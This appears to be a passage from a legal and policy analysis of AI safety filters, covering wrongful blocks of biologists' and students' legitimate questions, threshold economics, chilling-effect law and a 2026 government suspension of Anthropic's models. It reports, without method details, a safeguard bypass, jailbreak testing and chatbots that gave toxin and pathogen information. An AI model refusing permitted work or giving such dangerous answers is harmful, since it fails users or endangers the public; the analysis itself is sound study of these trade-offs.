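Professional biologists lost the most from Fable 5's filters, and the August change did little for them. Anthropic's own results give some idea of the loss. At launch, it said Mythos 5 had helped its protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. In September, it reported that nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs for new proteins attached to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 percent. An outside biologist using Fable for the same work would have got an Opus model instead. The loss is smaller than those figures suggest, because they compare Mythos with ordinary methods rather than with Opus. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* described results from both kinds of model and confirmed that life-science research was still blocked in the most capable one.

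A patient who asks about a lab result and gets a weaker answer loses a little, and the August change was aimed at such cases. A patient whose treatment arrives later because a researcher worked more slowly may lose a great deal, but nobody can identify that patient or prove that the filter caused the delay. Students are better off than either patient because Opus usually answers their questions well, and a textbook is often enough.

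Defenders of computer systems have to ask the same questions as attackers, because to repair a flaw, a programmer needs to find it, understand how someone could use it, and test the repair. SpeechMap reports that more than a hundred security executives, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter during the suspension arguing that the behavior that led to it was routine defensive work. SpeechMap adds that defenders outnumber attackers and repair software at scale, so blocking both groups does more harm than good. That may be true of finding flaws, which Anthropic has since allowed. The argument is less convincing for working attack code, because one attacker can use such code against thousands of unrepaired systems.

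These losses fall more unevenly than averages show. Fable 5 also had limits on help with building advanced AI models, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had not planned to show them to users. The Register quoted Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations". If those organizations sent 0.1 percent of the traffic, the limits would affect about 30 percent of their requests. If they sent much more, the share affected would be lower, but still far above 0.03 percent.

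Nationality can matter as well. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it offered the model only to a set of US organizations, though it said it was working to include international partners. A vaccine researcher in Nairobi would have faced the same filter as one in Boston without the same way around it. A classifier could also misjudge some languages or dialects more often than others, and an overall rate would not show this. Anthropic's announcements about Fable give no rates by language, country or profession.

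People who lose from a wrongful block often leave no record of the loss. A user who gets an acceptable answer from Opus has little reason to report the switch, even if Fable would have noticed something that Opus missed. At launch, Anthropic required all traffic on its strongest models to be stored for 30 days, partly to help it find false positives. After customers objected, it began letting eligible businesses use Fable with no data retention. This improves their privacy but leaves Anthropic with fewer blocked requests to review, so it may find fewer mistakes in future.

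### Who loses from missed harm

When a filter lets a harmful request through, the victim is often someone who has never used the product. It may also be the user, such as a person in crisis who gets information that makes self-harm easier. Neither has any say in where the company sets the filter's threshold. The company hears about such failures in ways it can't ignore, such as a lawsuit, a police inquiry or a newspaper story.

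*A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, a New York Times story by Dance, describes conversations with three companies' chatbots that were shared by Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. ChatGPT explained how to spread biological material from a weather balloon, Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock industries, and Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin. The conversations show that the safeguards failed at least three times when an expert asked the questions, but not how many attempts it took or whether a novice could have used the answers.

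Tests before release can't fully show how much harm a filter will miss. Anthropic had offered outsiders rewards for breaking Fable 5's safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a method that works for all kinds of requests. One outside partner found that the model complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. Yet by the third day after launch, Amazon's researchers had reported the bypass that led to the suspension. The bypass was much narrower than a universal jailbreak, but the testers had evidently missed something that mattered.

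Anecdotes about the two kinds of mistake are equally poor evidence of how often each happens, but they don't put equal pressure on a company. When a filter lets through a recipe for a toxin, the press reports it and names the company, but it doesn't report a drug trial that starts four months late because a filter blocked a legitimate request.

This affects the choice of threshold. By the test applied earlier to request filters, blocking does more good than harm when *r*, the share of answers that would be dangerous, is greater than *c* / (*c* + *h*), where *h* is the harm that a correct block prevents. But a company feels only part of each loss. If it bears a share *a* of the damage from wrongful blocks and a share *b* of missed harm, the threshold that suits the company is:

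***ac* / (*ac* + *bh*)**

Suppose a missed dangerous answer does 19 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Counting everyone's losses, the company should block a request once 5 percent of the answers would be dangerous. If the company bears 10 percent of the harm from wrongful blocks, through lost customers, and 40 percent of the harm from missed dangerous answers, through lawsuits and bad publicity, it does best for itself by blocking at about 1.3 percent. It will then block many requests that it ought to answer, even if everyone in the company is honest and its classifier is accurate.

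Catastrophes can reverse the result, because a company can't lose more than it has. Let *c* be 1 and *h* be 1,000,000, and suppose bankruptcy would cost the company only 1,000. To minimize everyone's losses, the company should block the request if even one answer in a million would be dangerous. But if it still bears a tenth of the damage from wrongful blocks, it minimizes its own losses by blocking only when the danger reaches about one in 10,000, a threshold 100 times too high.

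A company that followed only its own interest would therefore tend to block too much where harm is moderate and embarrassing, and too little where it could be enormous. Contrary to the second tendency, Anthropic set its widest safety margin in biology, where it thought the worst outcome could be catastrophic, and accepted months of ridicule and some unhappy customers. Its stated concern about weapons may have been the deciding reason, or it may have expected governments to punish a disaster far more severely than this simple calculation allows.

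## Whether filters and monitoring make people ask less

A filter can seem to improve because people are asking fewer questions. Suppose toxicologists would send a chatbot 10,000 harmless questions a month, and its filter wrongly blocks 5 percent of them, or 500. If the toxicologists grow frustrated or nervous and ask a fifth fewer questions, the filter will wrongly block only 400. The company's records will show fewer mistakes, even though 2,000 questions have gone unasked.

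Lawyers have a well-developed theory of why fear has a chilling effect, but much less evidence of how often it does.

### Choosing which mistake to prefer

Paul Freund introduced the term in a 1951 law review article, and the Supreme Court soon used the idea to strike down Cold War laws against communists. Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) supplied the theory that most lawyers still use. The theory starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. A writer who knows that an article is lawful still has to consider that a court might rule otherwise, and that even a successful defense costs money.

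Suppose a writer would earn $1,000 from an article and sees a 1 percent chance that a court will wrongly award $200,000 in damages. The expected loss is $2,000, so a writer who thinks only about money will drop the article. Readers then lose a lawful article even though nobody has sued.

Requiring more proof reduces wrongful punishments but lets more people who caused harm escape. No rule avoids both errors, so whoever writes the rule has to decide which is worse. Speech law usually leaves some harm unpunished. Youn (2013), in *The Chilling Effect and the Problem of Private Action*, cites Schauer for the assumption behind this choice, that protecting too much speech generally does less harm than protecting too little. Schauer did not object to deterrence itself. Libel law is supposed to discourage deliberate lies, and the chilling effect concerns only the lawful speech it also discourages.

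The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to libel in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). Alabama required people who criticized officials to guarantee that every factual claim was true. Justice Brennan wrote that critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and leave out true statements they might not be able to prove. The Court therefore protected even false statements about officials unless the speaker knew they were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Kendrick, in *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect*, calls this "strategic protection". On that account, an honest falsehood has no value of its own, and the law protects it so that people will risk saying true things.

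In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a speaker had consciously disregarded a substantial risk of making the target fear violence. The rule gives honest speakers more room for error, but Norton (2025) points out that it burdens people who receive threats and have no access to evidence of what the speaker was thinking.

Anthropic made the opposite choice when it launched Fable 5 and blocked nearly all biology questions. That doesn't contradict Schauer's reasoning, because the preference for speech depends on how bad each error is. A false accusation against a police commissioner does limited damage, and the commissioner can answer it, but a working method for spreading a pathogen could do far more damage. The legal preference is a better guide for filters on moderate harms, such as rude jokes or advice on picking locks.

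Kendrick accepts that chilling effects are real but doubts that anyone can measure them well enough to choose between rules. A judge would have to predict how much lawful speech a law discourages, then how much of it a different rule would restore. Intuition may be right about the direction of the effect, but it isn't precise enough to settle whether a libel rule should excuse carelessness or only honest mistakes. AI companies have a similar problem when they choose a filtering threshold, but unlike courts, they can run experiments.

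### The bookseller who had to read everything

A law aimed at one person can restrict what others get to read. The standard example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookshop, whether or not the bookseller knew what was in it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case, 72-year-old Eleazer Smith was sentenced to 30 days in jail for selling *Sweeter Than Life*, a pulp novel he had never read.

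The Court struck down the ordinance even though it punished only the sale of obscene books, which the Constitution doesn't protect. Justice Brennan reasoned that a bookseller in Smith's position would "tend to restrict the books he sells to those he has inspected", and he called this a censorship "hardly less virulent for being privately administered". Suppose a shop carries 5,000 titles, 50 of them obscene, and its owner has time to read 200. If the owner removes everything unread, the shop loses 4,800 titles, at least 4,750 of them lawful.

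California compared the ordinance to food laws that let a state punish shopkeepers who unknowingly sell contaminated food. The Court replied that the Constitution allows a state to make grocers the strictest censors of their goods, but does not allow it to do the same to booksellers. The state also argued that booksellers would lie about what they had read. The Court answered that prosecutors could prove knowledge from the circumstances, without a witness who had seen the bookseller read the book.

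Justice Black agreed with the result but thought the reasoning achieved little. He wrote that if knowledge is so easy to prove, a city can add a few words to its ordinance and go on jailing booksellers, who will be almost as frightened as before. The majority partly conceded the point by accepting that any obscenity law would cause some self-censorship. It also declined to say what a prosecutor must prove about a bookseller's state of mind.

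Brennan gave two reasons why the shelves would empty, and they apply differently to AI companies. The first was that a bookseller can read only so much. Automatic filters largely remove that limit because they can check every answer. The second was that a bookseller facing jail will be timid and also remove books that are probably lawful. Reading them doesn't help if the line between lawful and unlawful is unclear. A company liable for every harmful answer would likewise have reason to set a low threshold for blocking, however fast its filters worked. If it filtered requests, it would also be judging answers without reading them, much as a bookseller might refuse to stock anything from a particular publisher.

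### What courts accept as proof of chill

Booksellers can show a court the law that threatens them, but people who fear surveillance often can't show that anyone has watched them, and the Supreme Court has rejected several of their lawsuits.

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists complained that the US Army was monitoring lawful protests during the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to hear the claim because a "subjective 'chill'" was not a present harm or a specific threat of future harm. It took the same position in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which lawyers, journalists and others said that a 2008 surveillance law had made them avoid confidential conversations with people abroad. The Court held that they could not sue because they could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was likely to. Hardly anyone could have met this requirement,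 because the National Security Agency doesn't tell people when it listens to them.

Other claimants have succeeded with less. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Court protected a civil rights group's membership list because disclosure would discourage people from joining. The Court went further in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give the state the same list of major donors that they already filed with the federal government, and it kept the information confidential. Six justices struck the rule down because it might discourage donors. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority had not required the charities to show any actual burden.

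Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky argue that these rulings can't be reconciled, and that justices accept or dismiss claims of chill to suit the result they want. They propose a test with three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a government action has led them to hold back their own speech, or is likely to.
2. They prove that a reasonable person in the same position would also hold back.
3. The government can still win by showing that the chill is unlikely, or that its reasons are good enough and the rule is suitably narrow.

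Under this test, the lawyers in *Clapper* would have had to show that a reasonable lawyer with a duty of confidentiality would have stopped using the phone, which seems likely, rather than prove that anyone had intercepted their calls. The government could then have defended the program on its merits. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky expect more lawsuits as a result, but think the second step would screen out claims that rest on paranoia.

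That step is also the part of the test most vulnerable to Kendrick's objection. A judge or jury would have to decide what a reasonable person would do, usually without measurements, and might decide by instinct. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky reply that any claim of chill requires estimating speech that never happened, and that difficulty is a poor reason not to try. Their test would at least make judges ask the same question each time.

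The chilling-effect doctrine would not help most chatbot users, because they are reacting to a company's rules, not a government's. Youn distinguishes chill caused by an unconstitutional government act from chill caused by private reactions, even when a lawful government act made those reactions possible. Her main example is *Doe v. Reed* (2010), where signers of a petition against benefits for same-sex couples feared harassment if their names became public. Youn warns that protecting speakers from private reactions can restrict other people's lawful speech, such as criticism of the petition.

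A company that wants to know whether its rules discourage harmless questions can still use the second step. It would ask whether a sensible nurse who knows what the company tells users about monitoring and bans would hesitate to type the question.

### Reading about terrorism after June 2013

The best-known evidence that surveillance changes what people read comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden that showed how widely the NSA monitored the internet. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) recounts Penney's earlier study comparing Wikipedia traffic before and after the news.

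Penney studied 48 articles on subjects, such as "dirty bomb" and "Al Qaeda", that came from a list of keywords the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. A survey confirmed that internet users regarded these subjects as sensitive. The articles received nearly 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. After June 2013, average monthly views fell by 526,614, or 19.5 percent.

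A simple comparison of averages can mislead if traffic was already rising or falling. Penney therefore fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them at June 2013. The same method applied to three groups of less sensitive articles gave these results:

| Articles | Estimated change in monthly views at June 2013 | Chance of a result this large if nothing had changed |
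|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | −693,617 | Under 1% |
| 25 on security | −24,638 | 84% |
| 34 on infrastructure | −12,721 | 77% |
| 26 most popular | −1,716,643 | 53% |

Traffic to the terrorism articles dropped suddenly, and the drop is very unlikely to be random variation. The infrastructure articles are the most useful comparison, because the trend lines fitted their traffic well and showed almost no change. The popular articles are much less useful. Their estimated drop was larger than the one for terrorism, but their traffic varied so much that the estimate is consistent with either a large fall or a large rise.

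Penney also found that the trend in views of the terrorism articles reversed after the disclosures, which suggests a lasting effect. Views had been rising by about 41,421 a month. Penney writes that they then fell by 67,513 a month, but the paper's table lists that figure as the change in the trend. If the table is right, views fell by about 26,092 a month (67,513 minus 41,421), less than half the rate given in the text.

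The study also can't rule out that something else reduced interest in terrorism at about the same time. For instance, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have pushed traffic up just before the disclosures. Penney left the article on Hamas out of the trend analysis as an outlier. That was reasonable, since fighting in Gaza probably drew bursts of readers to it, but the exclusion also made the decline look clearer. Page views don't show who stopped reading or why, and some of those people may have read about the same subjects elsewhere.

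Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches instead, and Penney reports that they also found a chilling effect after the Snowden disclosures. Because the two data sources agree, an error in the Wikipedia figures is a less likely explanation. But both studies depend on the same date, so anything else that made people less curious about terrorism that summer could have affected both.

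If the decline was a chilling effect, nearly all the lost reading was harmless. Even if one in 10,000 of the 526,614 views missing each month had come from somebody planning an attack, that would be about 53 views.

Penney thinks these results count against Schauer. Reading Wikipedia was legal, and there were no reports of arrests for it, so readers had no punishment to fear. Penney also cites research showing that people often don't know the law, seldom weigh costs and benefits as the theory assumes, and respond only slightly to the threat of punishment. Penney proposes instead that people who feel watched and unsure of what is acceptable tend to conform to what they think others expect.

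The argument is only partly convincing. Much of the research on deterrence concerns people who commit crimes, who may be less cautious than someone looking up "dirty bomb" out of curiosity. Penney also accepts that, in theory, surveillance can chill people who fear that it makes a false accusation more likely. A Wikipedia reader could have had that fear without hearing of any arrests. Page views alone can't show whether readers stayed away because of that fear or because they wished to conform.

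Penney, unlike Schauer, points out that people may change what they say instead of falling silent, and a count of questions would not show this. A nurse who feels watched might still ask about ricin but add a paragraph about the hospital, or might ask about "plant poisons" in general and get a less useful answer.

### Being refused, being watched and fearing a ban

The Wikipedia readers had lost no access and received no warnings. A chatbot user may stop asking for those reasons too, so a fall in questions can have at least three causes. A simple formula keeps them apart. Let *v* be the value of a useful answer, *s* the chance the user expects of getting one, and *e* the effort of asking. Let *w* be the discomfort of being watched, *g* the chance the user expects of losing the account, and *L* the loss if that happens. The user asks only if:

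***sv* > *e* + *w* + *gL***

Suppose a useful answer is worth 10 points to a chemist, and asking takes away 1 point. If the chemist expects a useful answer 90 percent of the time, the expected benefit is 9 points, so the chemist asks. After several refusals, the chemist may lower that estimate to 5 percent. The expected benefit is then only 0.5 points, so the chemist stops asking. Even with a 90 percent chance of a useful answer, the chemist would stop if discomfort at being watched took away 8 points or more. A 1 in 500 chance of a ban would have the same effect if the account held years of work worth 5,000 points to the chemist, because the expected loss would be 10 points.

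The chemist decides whether to ask based on the perceived chance of a ban, not the actual chance. If the company bans only one chemist in 100,000 but never says so, an alarming story about a single ban can deter as many questions as a strict policy.

The chemist stopped asking because refusals made it seem pointless, not out of fear, so this isn't strictly a chilling effect. Fewer wrongful blocks would bring back users who were tired of refusals, but not those who dislike being watched. The causes should also affect behavior differently. Frustrated users would probably drop the subjects that the chatbot refuses and take those questions elsewhere. Users who feel watched would probably avoid sensitive subjects even if the chatbot has never refused them anything. Users who fear a ban might keep asking, but from a second account.

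The two kinds of filter and later enforcement contribute to each cause in different ways:

| Cause | Request filter | Output filter | Later enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being refused | Yes, before there is any answer | Yes, sometimes after part of an answer | Only if the company also restricts what the account can ask |
| Being watched | Software reads the question | Software reads the answer, and often the question too | Strongest, because it needs records and sometimes human readers |
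| Fearing a ban | Only if a flag counts against the account | Only if a flag counts against the account | Yes, directly |

Request filters probably discourage more harmless questions than output filters do, because they refuse some questions that would have had safe answers. Output filters may feel more intrusive to users who know that they read private answers. But most people are unlikely to know which filter they have met, and they probably worry more about what happens to the record, since a filter that stores questions for a reviewer gives them more to fear than one that keeps nothing.

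These causes also overlap. A user who knows that OpenAI can restrict an account or notify the police may treat a single refusal as a warning. After a case like the Tumbler Ridge shooting, companies face pressure to report more. More reporting might prevent an attack, but it might also discourage someone who is frightened by their own violent thoughts from describing them to a chatbot, even if the chatbot would have urged them to get help.

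Some users worry more about how other people will react than about the company or the police. Calvert (2025), in *Fear of Speaking Out Online*, lists job loss, social ostracism and violence alongside legal penalties as reasons people censor themselves. Ostracism should matter less with chatbots than on social media because most people ask chatbots questions in private, but it becomes a concern if an employer can read the conversations or a leak makes them public.

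### What would settle the question

No study has compared how many harmless questions request filters, output filters and later enforcement each discourage. The closest chatbot experiment, by Zheng and colleagues, compared refusal styles. Participants preferred partial answers to flat refusals, so partial answers might keep people asking. But the participants had no account to lose, and the experiment didn't measure whether they would ask again.

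Joseph Perla said that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of interruptions, which suggests they were frustrated. The businesses that objected to Anthropic's 30-day storage rule evidently cared about records, though a company protecting trade secrets has different reasons from a patient asking about an illness. These are hints, but neither shows how many harmless questions people chose not to ask.

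Anthropic probably already has data that could help show whether refusals discourage people from asking. Its August 2026 update let through many more questions about symptoms and coursework, but not about toxicology. If refusals had been discouraging people, questions about symptoms should have risen in the following weeks by more than questions about toxicology or unrelated subjects. This test would be Penney's method in reverse, and it would have the same weakness, because something else might have changed in August. For example, the start of the school year would increase coursework questions anyway.

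A randomized trial would be more reliable. The company could give one group of users a request filter and another an output filter, tuned to miss the same amount of harm, and count how many people in each group later ask about biology. It would need large groups because such questions are rare. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who ask in each group, a standard formula for the number of users needed per group is:

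***n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

The factor of 7.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when none exists. If 2 percent of one group and 1.8 percent of the other would ask, each group needs about 73,000 people. Most academic researchers can't recruit that many, but it is a small fraction of a major chatbot's users.

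The company could test the effect of being watched in a similar way, by truthfully telling one group of users that it would delete their conversations immediately and another that it would keep them for 30 days. Fear of bans and police reports would be harder to test, because news of a single arrest would reach every group at once, and the users it frightened most might leave before the company could count their questions.

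## When a government has a hand in the filter

A company that tightens its own filter doesn't raise a First Amendment question, even if the change deters many people from asking. But in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold its two strongest models from foreign nationals, and lifted the order only after Anthropic trained a stricter filter. Prior restraint law might have applied directly, but the dispute ended before any court could rule on the question.

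### The order, the shutdown and the return

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. Developers could then give the government up to 30 days' access to those models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order's section on reviews disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

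That disclaimer covers only the section it appears in. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement under export control law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter that arrived on June 12 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It gave no details of the security concern. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* describes the letter, which Bloomberg had obtained. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that those cut off included the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models.

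The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was, and Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and shown the "operability of a cyber weapon". He added that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair it. It later reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. If so, the shutdown kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

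The talks that followed were private. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its stricter cybersecurity classifier. In a statement quoted by GovCon Wire, Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

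Also on June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organizations that the government had vetted. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence company RANE, says OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default".

The rules for later releases are secret. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered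 and who had access to it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*). As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The directive as a prior restraint

The June 12 directive worked much like a licensing law. Anthropic needed official permission before its models could answer a foreign user, and the letter set no standard for granting it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The decision resembles Emerson's "stroke of the pen", although here a cabinet secretary made it.

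The government could point out that the directive covered only foreigners, and that the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. It could also argue that Americans lost access because of how Anthropic chose to comply. But Judge DuBois rejected a similar defense when Pennsylvania blamed internet providers for their crude blocks, and many of the foreigners lived in the United States, where the First Amendment protects them.

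A judge might have decided the case without reaching the First Amendment, because the statutory basis was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied it to foreigners everywhere. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user never receives the model's code or its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Commerce could reply that foreign companies can train a rival model on Fable's answers. But people can also work out a program's source code from its executable version, and export rules still don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United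 States as an export.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company with Canadian developers working in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive set aside. It dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a post by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The directive therefore stopped two products for more than two weeks without a court ruling on whether it was lawful.

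The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. According to the national security law website Lawfare, the State Department refused him permission to share either one, and a district court ruled in his favor. The Commerce Department later took over encryption licensing. In 1999, two of three appeals judges also sided with Bernstein. They found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed little supervision by courts.

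*Bernstein* is weak authority because the appeals court withdrew the decision when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before any rehearing. The case also differs from Anthropic's in an important way, since Bernstein wrote Snuffle, while nobody at Anthropic writes Fable's answers.

### A capability or a message

The government's best answer is that it regulated a capability rather than expression. Officials worried that Fable 5 could find and exploit software flaws, not that it might persuade anyone, and the directive named no topic or viewpoint. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick explaining the end of the controls in terms of "diversion risks", a term export officials could also use for a machine tool. It refers to the danger that a controlled item will reach the wrong hands.

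The government made a version of this argument in *Bernstein*, and the majority replied that a program can do something and still express ideas. Another appeals court was more receptive to the argument in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it. That reasoning fits working attack code well, but it fits an explanation of how an attack works less well, because the explanation does nothing until a person reads it and acts.

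Courts still review a restriction on explanations when its purpose is security, but that purpose may help the government win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), activists wanted to teach banned groups how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government argued that the ban on aiding terrorists regulated conduct rather than speech. The Supreme Court applied a demanding test because the activists' conduct consisted of communicating a message. It then upheld the ban, deferring heavily to the government's judgment about security.

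Even if this reasoning justifies restricting attack code, it doesn't easily extend to the whole directive, which also stopped a Canadian developer from using Fable 5 to draft a contract. Rozenshtein explains that the government would have to defend the wider ban as a precaution, by arguing that the filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from the rest. The ban's legality would then depend partly on how well Anthropic's filters worked.

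That makes the standard for the filters crucial. Anthropic objected that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, nobody could release a new model. Ball and colleagues' proofs give this some support, since a fast request filter can't be guaranteed to meet a standard that allows no failures. A government could reasonably require less, such as a filter that makes serious attacks rare and difficult, but the letter contained no specific standard.

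### Whether an AI answer is speech

These arguments are strongest if the First Amendment protects what a model writes. Salib argues that it does not, at least in the way it protects an author, because no protected speaker is communicating. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of a chatbot that says Paul is the best Beatle. The user and everybody at OpenAI might disagree with that, so it is hard to say whose opinion it is.

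Salib would still give the output some protection, as courts do when a law regulates tools for speaking or the act of listening. A city may limit the volume of loudspeakers at a rally, but the limit has to serve a real purpose and leave people other ways to be heard. Under such a test, the government would need evidence that its restriction achieved something, and Pennsylvania lost because it lacked that evidence. If older models could produce the same exploit, the June directive would have the same weakness.

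Other scholars, including Lyons, favor much stronger protection. An article in Lawfare calls language models "pure speech" that strict scrutiny should protect, which means the government must show a compelling reason and a rule closely fitted to that reason. The article concedes that this is contestable. The strongest objection is that a model trained on speech also does things that speech does not, such as operate other software.

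In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Cass Sunstein argues that people have a right to receive what software produces even though the software itself has no rights, so a First Amendment claim need not depend on the speaker's rights. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) supports this idea. The Post Office had held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because it burdened Americans who wanted to read the material, and did not consider whether the foreign senders had any rights. By the same reasoning, a nurse in Ohio who lost access to Fable 5 might have a claim even if neither Anthropic nor the model did. Sunstein's argument doesn't show how strong that claim is, since nobody has a right to receive every kind of information.

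A court faced this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused, saying she was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the words were speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, so an argument like Sunstein's could still be made. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not provide a final answer.

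Federal appeals courts still disagree about the older question of when the First Amendment covers computer code, and a petition filed in August 2026 asked the Supreme Court to resolve it. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. This seems sensible for filters too, because the procedures would reduce mistakes even if a court later decided that the Constitution did not require them.

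### Pressure without a formal order

The public record contains no formal order for the limited release of GPT-5.6 or for the particular classifier that Anthropic added. Officials can restrict speech without one, as the Supreme Court recognized in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In that case, a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor at least 35 notices listing titles it considered objectionable for young readers. The commission thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done in response.

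The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, and the state argued that it merely gave advice. But the Court noted that in practice the distributor had stopped selling the listed books and returned unsold copies, because people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The justices called this a system of informal censorship and treated it as a prior restraint. They still allowed officials to consult a distributor privately if the aim was really to help it obey the law. The government could describe its talks with Anthropic that way.

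The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, accused New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, of offering to overlook unrelated violations if the insurer Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices held that this conduct, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Vullo could criticize the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not use her regulatory power to suppress the group's views. The Court considered whether the official had authority over the company, what the official said, and whether the company took it as a threat.

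By those measures, the request to OpenAI looks coercive. The government had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so it did not need to make an explicit threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider what the Anthropic suspension means for companies' compliance with the voluntary policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had argued from the start that the June order created an involuntary system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right.

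But the NRA also had to show that the coercion was aimed at its speech. Rhode Island disliked certain books, and Vullo allegedly disliked the NRA's message. Nobody has shown that officials wanted to suppress any idea that GPT-5.6 might express. SpeechMap concludes that the legal doctrines on government pressure don't apply because speech was never the target. That is probably right about informal pressure, but it is too broad as a description of the First Amendment, since courts also review formal rules that burden lawful speech by accident, as Judge DuBois did in Pennsylvania.

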